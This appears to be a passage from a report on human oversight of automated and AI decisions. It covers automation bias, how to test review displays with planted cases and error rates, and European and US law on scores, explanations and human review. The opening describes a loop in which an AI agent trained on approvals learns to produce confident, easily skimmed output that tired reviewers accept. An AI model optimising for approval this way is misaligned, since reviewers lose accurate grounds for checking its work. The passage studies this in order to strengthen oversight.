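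They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals could teach the agent to produce more of it.

Proposals for changing the review procedure cover both the software and the organisation around it. Developers can specify what an agent may do without asking, so that it asks people only about decisions that need judgement. The agent can present finished work for review instead of asking about every step. It must wait for a person to verify any consequential action before taking it. An agent in a benefits office might gather payslips and draft letters by itself but need approval to stop a payment.

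The organisation can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have reviewers regularly do the work without AI. It can also bar anyone from reviewing actions they stand to gain from. In the benefits office, this would rule out a reviewer whose bonus depends on savings.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers can also game the measures, for example by rejecting a few harmless requests each day if their manager tracks disagreement. Speed is hard to interpret too. In Spillner and colleagues' study, final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, but the quick decisions may have been the easy ones.

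The paper argues for its proposals but does not test them. Some of the proposals draw on experiments like the one with the meals, but those experiments involved single recommendations, not an agent's long series of actions.

### How to test a display

An organisation can test its own display instead of relying on other people's experiments. The benefits office could start by randomly assigning officials to the current dashboard or a new one. Randomly assigning claims instead would require fewer officials, but each official would use both displays and might apply what they learned from one to the other. If a claim comes back, officials should review it on the same display as before. Each group should also decide the same number of claims, to avoid the problem in the parole study.

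The office then needs cases with known answers. It can take closed claims that investigators have settled, attach a correct recommendation to some and a wrong one to others, and mix them into the officials' ordinary work. No payment would depend on these planted cases. They should make up a small share of the workload, because people search differently when errors become more or less common. Another useful precaution comes from Vicente and Matute's experiments, in which the simulated AI made no errors in the first ten samples so that an early mistake would not put people off it. Staff should know that the office plants cases, but not which ones.

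The office should measure two error rates:

wrongly accepted = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations shown

wrongly rejected = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations shown

A display that makes people more suspicious will usually lower the first and raise the second. Suppose every planted recommendation is to stop a payment, and each display receives 100 wrong ones and 100 right ones. The office can apply the resulting rates to its own 670 flags, of which 27% are right, and to the 1,350 flags in the other town's office, of which 67% are right:

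| | Current display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly accepted | 60% | 40% |
| Wrongly rejected | 10% | 25% |
| Errors in the first office | 312 | 241 |
| Errors in the other town's office | 360 | 405 |

The new display reduces errors in the first office and increases them in the second, although officials respond to it in the same way in both. Which display is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If stopping an honest claimant's payment is four times as bad as missing a fraud, the new display is better in the second office too, with a weighted error total of 945 against 1,170 for the old display.

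With 100 cases of each kind per display, a test would detect differences of this size about four times in five if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same official are not independent, so the office should involve more officials instead of giving a few of them many more files.

Error rates do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. To find out, the office could ask some officials to decide both before and after they see the display, and count how often they switch in each direction, as Matschak and colleagues did. These officials should be a separate group, because deciding first may itself change how people use the advice.

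The office could also remove the notification letter from some planted files and record how many officials notice. This would test whether a rights check makes officials pay more attention to the claimant or only gives them three more boxes to tick. The office should repeat the test after several months, since the effect of a new screen can fade, as it did for the risk score in the large western county.

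## Legal rules on scores and human review

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone. An organisation could try to avoid the restrictions by having software produce only a score and an employee sign the decision. Courts and legislators have therefore had to settle when a score counts as a decision, and what a reviewer must do for the review to be genuine.

### When a score counts as a decision

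Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this right to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks and other businesses a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said that its customers made the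 actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has a significant effect. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To establish a significant effect, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

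The CJEU also considered the consequences of the opposite ruling, that only the bank had made a decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not have done so because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person does not have to object first. Even when an exception applies, they can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The ruling did not entitle OQ to a loan, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

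As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision or only as evidence, depending on how a lender uses it. The finding also concerns agreement between the scores and lending decisions, which can overstate the scores' influence, as in Dane County. A careful lender might refuse most people with low scores even without seeing the scores.

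If officials at the benefits office upheld nearly every flag, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The case would differ from SCHUFA's because the same office produces and uses the score, so it could explain it. The claimant might do better to argue that the human review was a formality. This argument has support in guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, which state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply automated results without any real influence on them.

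### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a company must tell someone it has scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

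The CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A benefits office could write, "The system flagged your claim because your income changed three times in six months. It would not have flagged your claim if your income had changed once." The claimant could then send payslips showing that the changes came from ordinary differences in working hours.

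If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The explanation is mainly meant to let people contest the decision. Claimants often know things that neither the system nor the official does, so the explanation may be more useful to them than to the official. But the right the CJEU described applies to solely automated decisions. An office whose officials genuinely review each flag may therefore owe claimants less explanation under the GDPR than an office with no reviewers, although other laws may require it to give reasons.

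In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. One change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban on automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

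The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported soon afterwards that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged in late October 2026, and the CJEU's interpretation still applied.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

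The EU's AI Act sets rules for systems with "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable reviewers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

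Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Article 14 addresses over-reliance on AI, but the Act has no matching duty about under-reliance, although the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight. A provider that considered only Article 14 might encourage reviewers to doubt good advice as well as bad.

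Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, and awareness is easier to provide than better decisions. A provider might claim to comply by adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual. There is a good argument that this is not enough, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a paragraph that changes nobody's behaviour does little to help them do so.

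Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many causes of automation bias. The company that sold the benefits office its software cannot stop the office from giving two officials 670 flags a week. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias.

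Enforcement will be difficult too. One wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because unbiased officials also make mistakes, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. An inspector could look for patterns, such as hundreds of approvals that each took a few seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

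Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 30% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9% of them. The real figure would probably be higher, since a close resemblance that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the other. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can be especially harmful.

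None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including benefits, credit and recruitment. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already in use by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed its software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied.

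The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Written cautions and qualified reviewers

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made the tool kept its method secret.

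The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that presents a COMPAS score to a judge must also include written cautions:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so the report cannot show how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
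- The scores come from data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

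These cautions are more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but none contains an error rate. A judge who reads that studies have raised questions about scores for minority offenders still does not know how much to discount the score. A judge can also easily meet the requirement for independent reasons without ignoring the score. Like Green and Chen's participants, a judge may not notice the score's influence, and could sincerely list other reasons for a sentence that the score had made longer.

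The Wisconsin court required a warning that the method is secret, whereas the CJEU requires companies to explain the result and to show a court or authority whatever they want to keep secret. The European cases concern credit, but a defendant facing prison needs an explanation at least as much as a customer seeking a phone contract.

Other laws reserve certain decisions for a qualified person. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. California has had a similar law since 2025. The Arizona rule lets insurers approve claims automatically, so it requires human review where a mistake is most likely to harm the patient.

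A medically qualified reviewer may still not look at the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Arizona's requirement of individual review seems to forbid rejecting requests this way, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would have to prove that a fast review was not independent.

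### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that such laws can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require, and he concludes from the research that people cannot do it reliably.

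His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that letting a government use a doubtful algorithm as long as a person has the final say makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions that are subject to "meaningful human review". When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

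Green's conclusion about people's abilities is too pessimistic for some settings, such as Allegheny County's hotline and Dane County's court. But the people there had information that the tool lacked, and a law that merely requires human review does not give reviewers such information. His point about legitimacy holds even where reviewers are useful, if legislators rely on a safeguard without checking that it works. The SCHUFA ruling closes part of this loophole, because the score is still an automated decision when a bank employee signs off on it.

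One reply to Green is that human review also gives people someone to contest a decision with. The CJEU treats the right to an explanation as a way to help people contest decisions. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, so his evidence has little bearing on appeals. An official who would not have noticed a mistake in the file may still correct it when a claimant brings a payslip that shows the error.

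Appeals help only the people who file them. Suppose the office stops payments to all 490 honest claimants whom the system flags, 30% of them appeal, and officials correct 90% of those cases. About 132 people get their money back and 358 do not. People with little time or a poor command of the language are probably less likely to appeal, so the uncorrected errors may fall on those least able to cope with them. The right to reply is more useful if the office has to offer it before stopping the payment.

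Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. He does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms, and his proposal is compatible with a right of appeal. Public review could stop an office from adopting a system that is wrong about 73% of the people it flags, while an appeal could help one of those people.

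### Which duties match the evidence

| Duty | Closest evidence | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Make reviewers aware of automation bias, or add written cautions | General warnings reduced errors in one experiment and barely changed them in another | Weakly |
| Let reviewers override the system | Judges followed advice to detain more often when an election made mistakes costlier for them | Well, if overriding carries no penalty |
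| Require independent judgement from a qualified person | Deciding first or waiting for advice reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed | Partly, as the law does not require either |
| Explain the result to the person affected | Explanations helped reviewers when they made advice easy to check | Plausibly, but the experiments did not test the people affected |
| Show that oversight works before using a system (Green's proposal) | Displays and procedures that worked in one setting failed in others | Well, because each organisation would test its own |

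Of the existing legal duties, the requirement that officials be able to override the system is the best supported, but the evidence concerns the burden of overriding more than the power to do so. An office could comply with Article 14 and still discourage overrides by making officials justify every flag they clear to a supervisor. It could correct this imbalance by requiring the same justification for every flag they uphold.

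None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to tell reviewers how their past cases turned out, although such feedback had one of the clearest effects on reliance in the experiments. Article 14's duty to help reviewers understand a system's limitations could reasonably include giving them this feedback. The benefits office could meet such a duty by sending officials the results of investigations into a random sample of the claims they had upheld and cleared.
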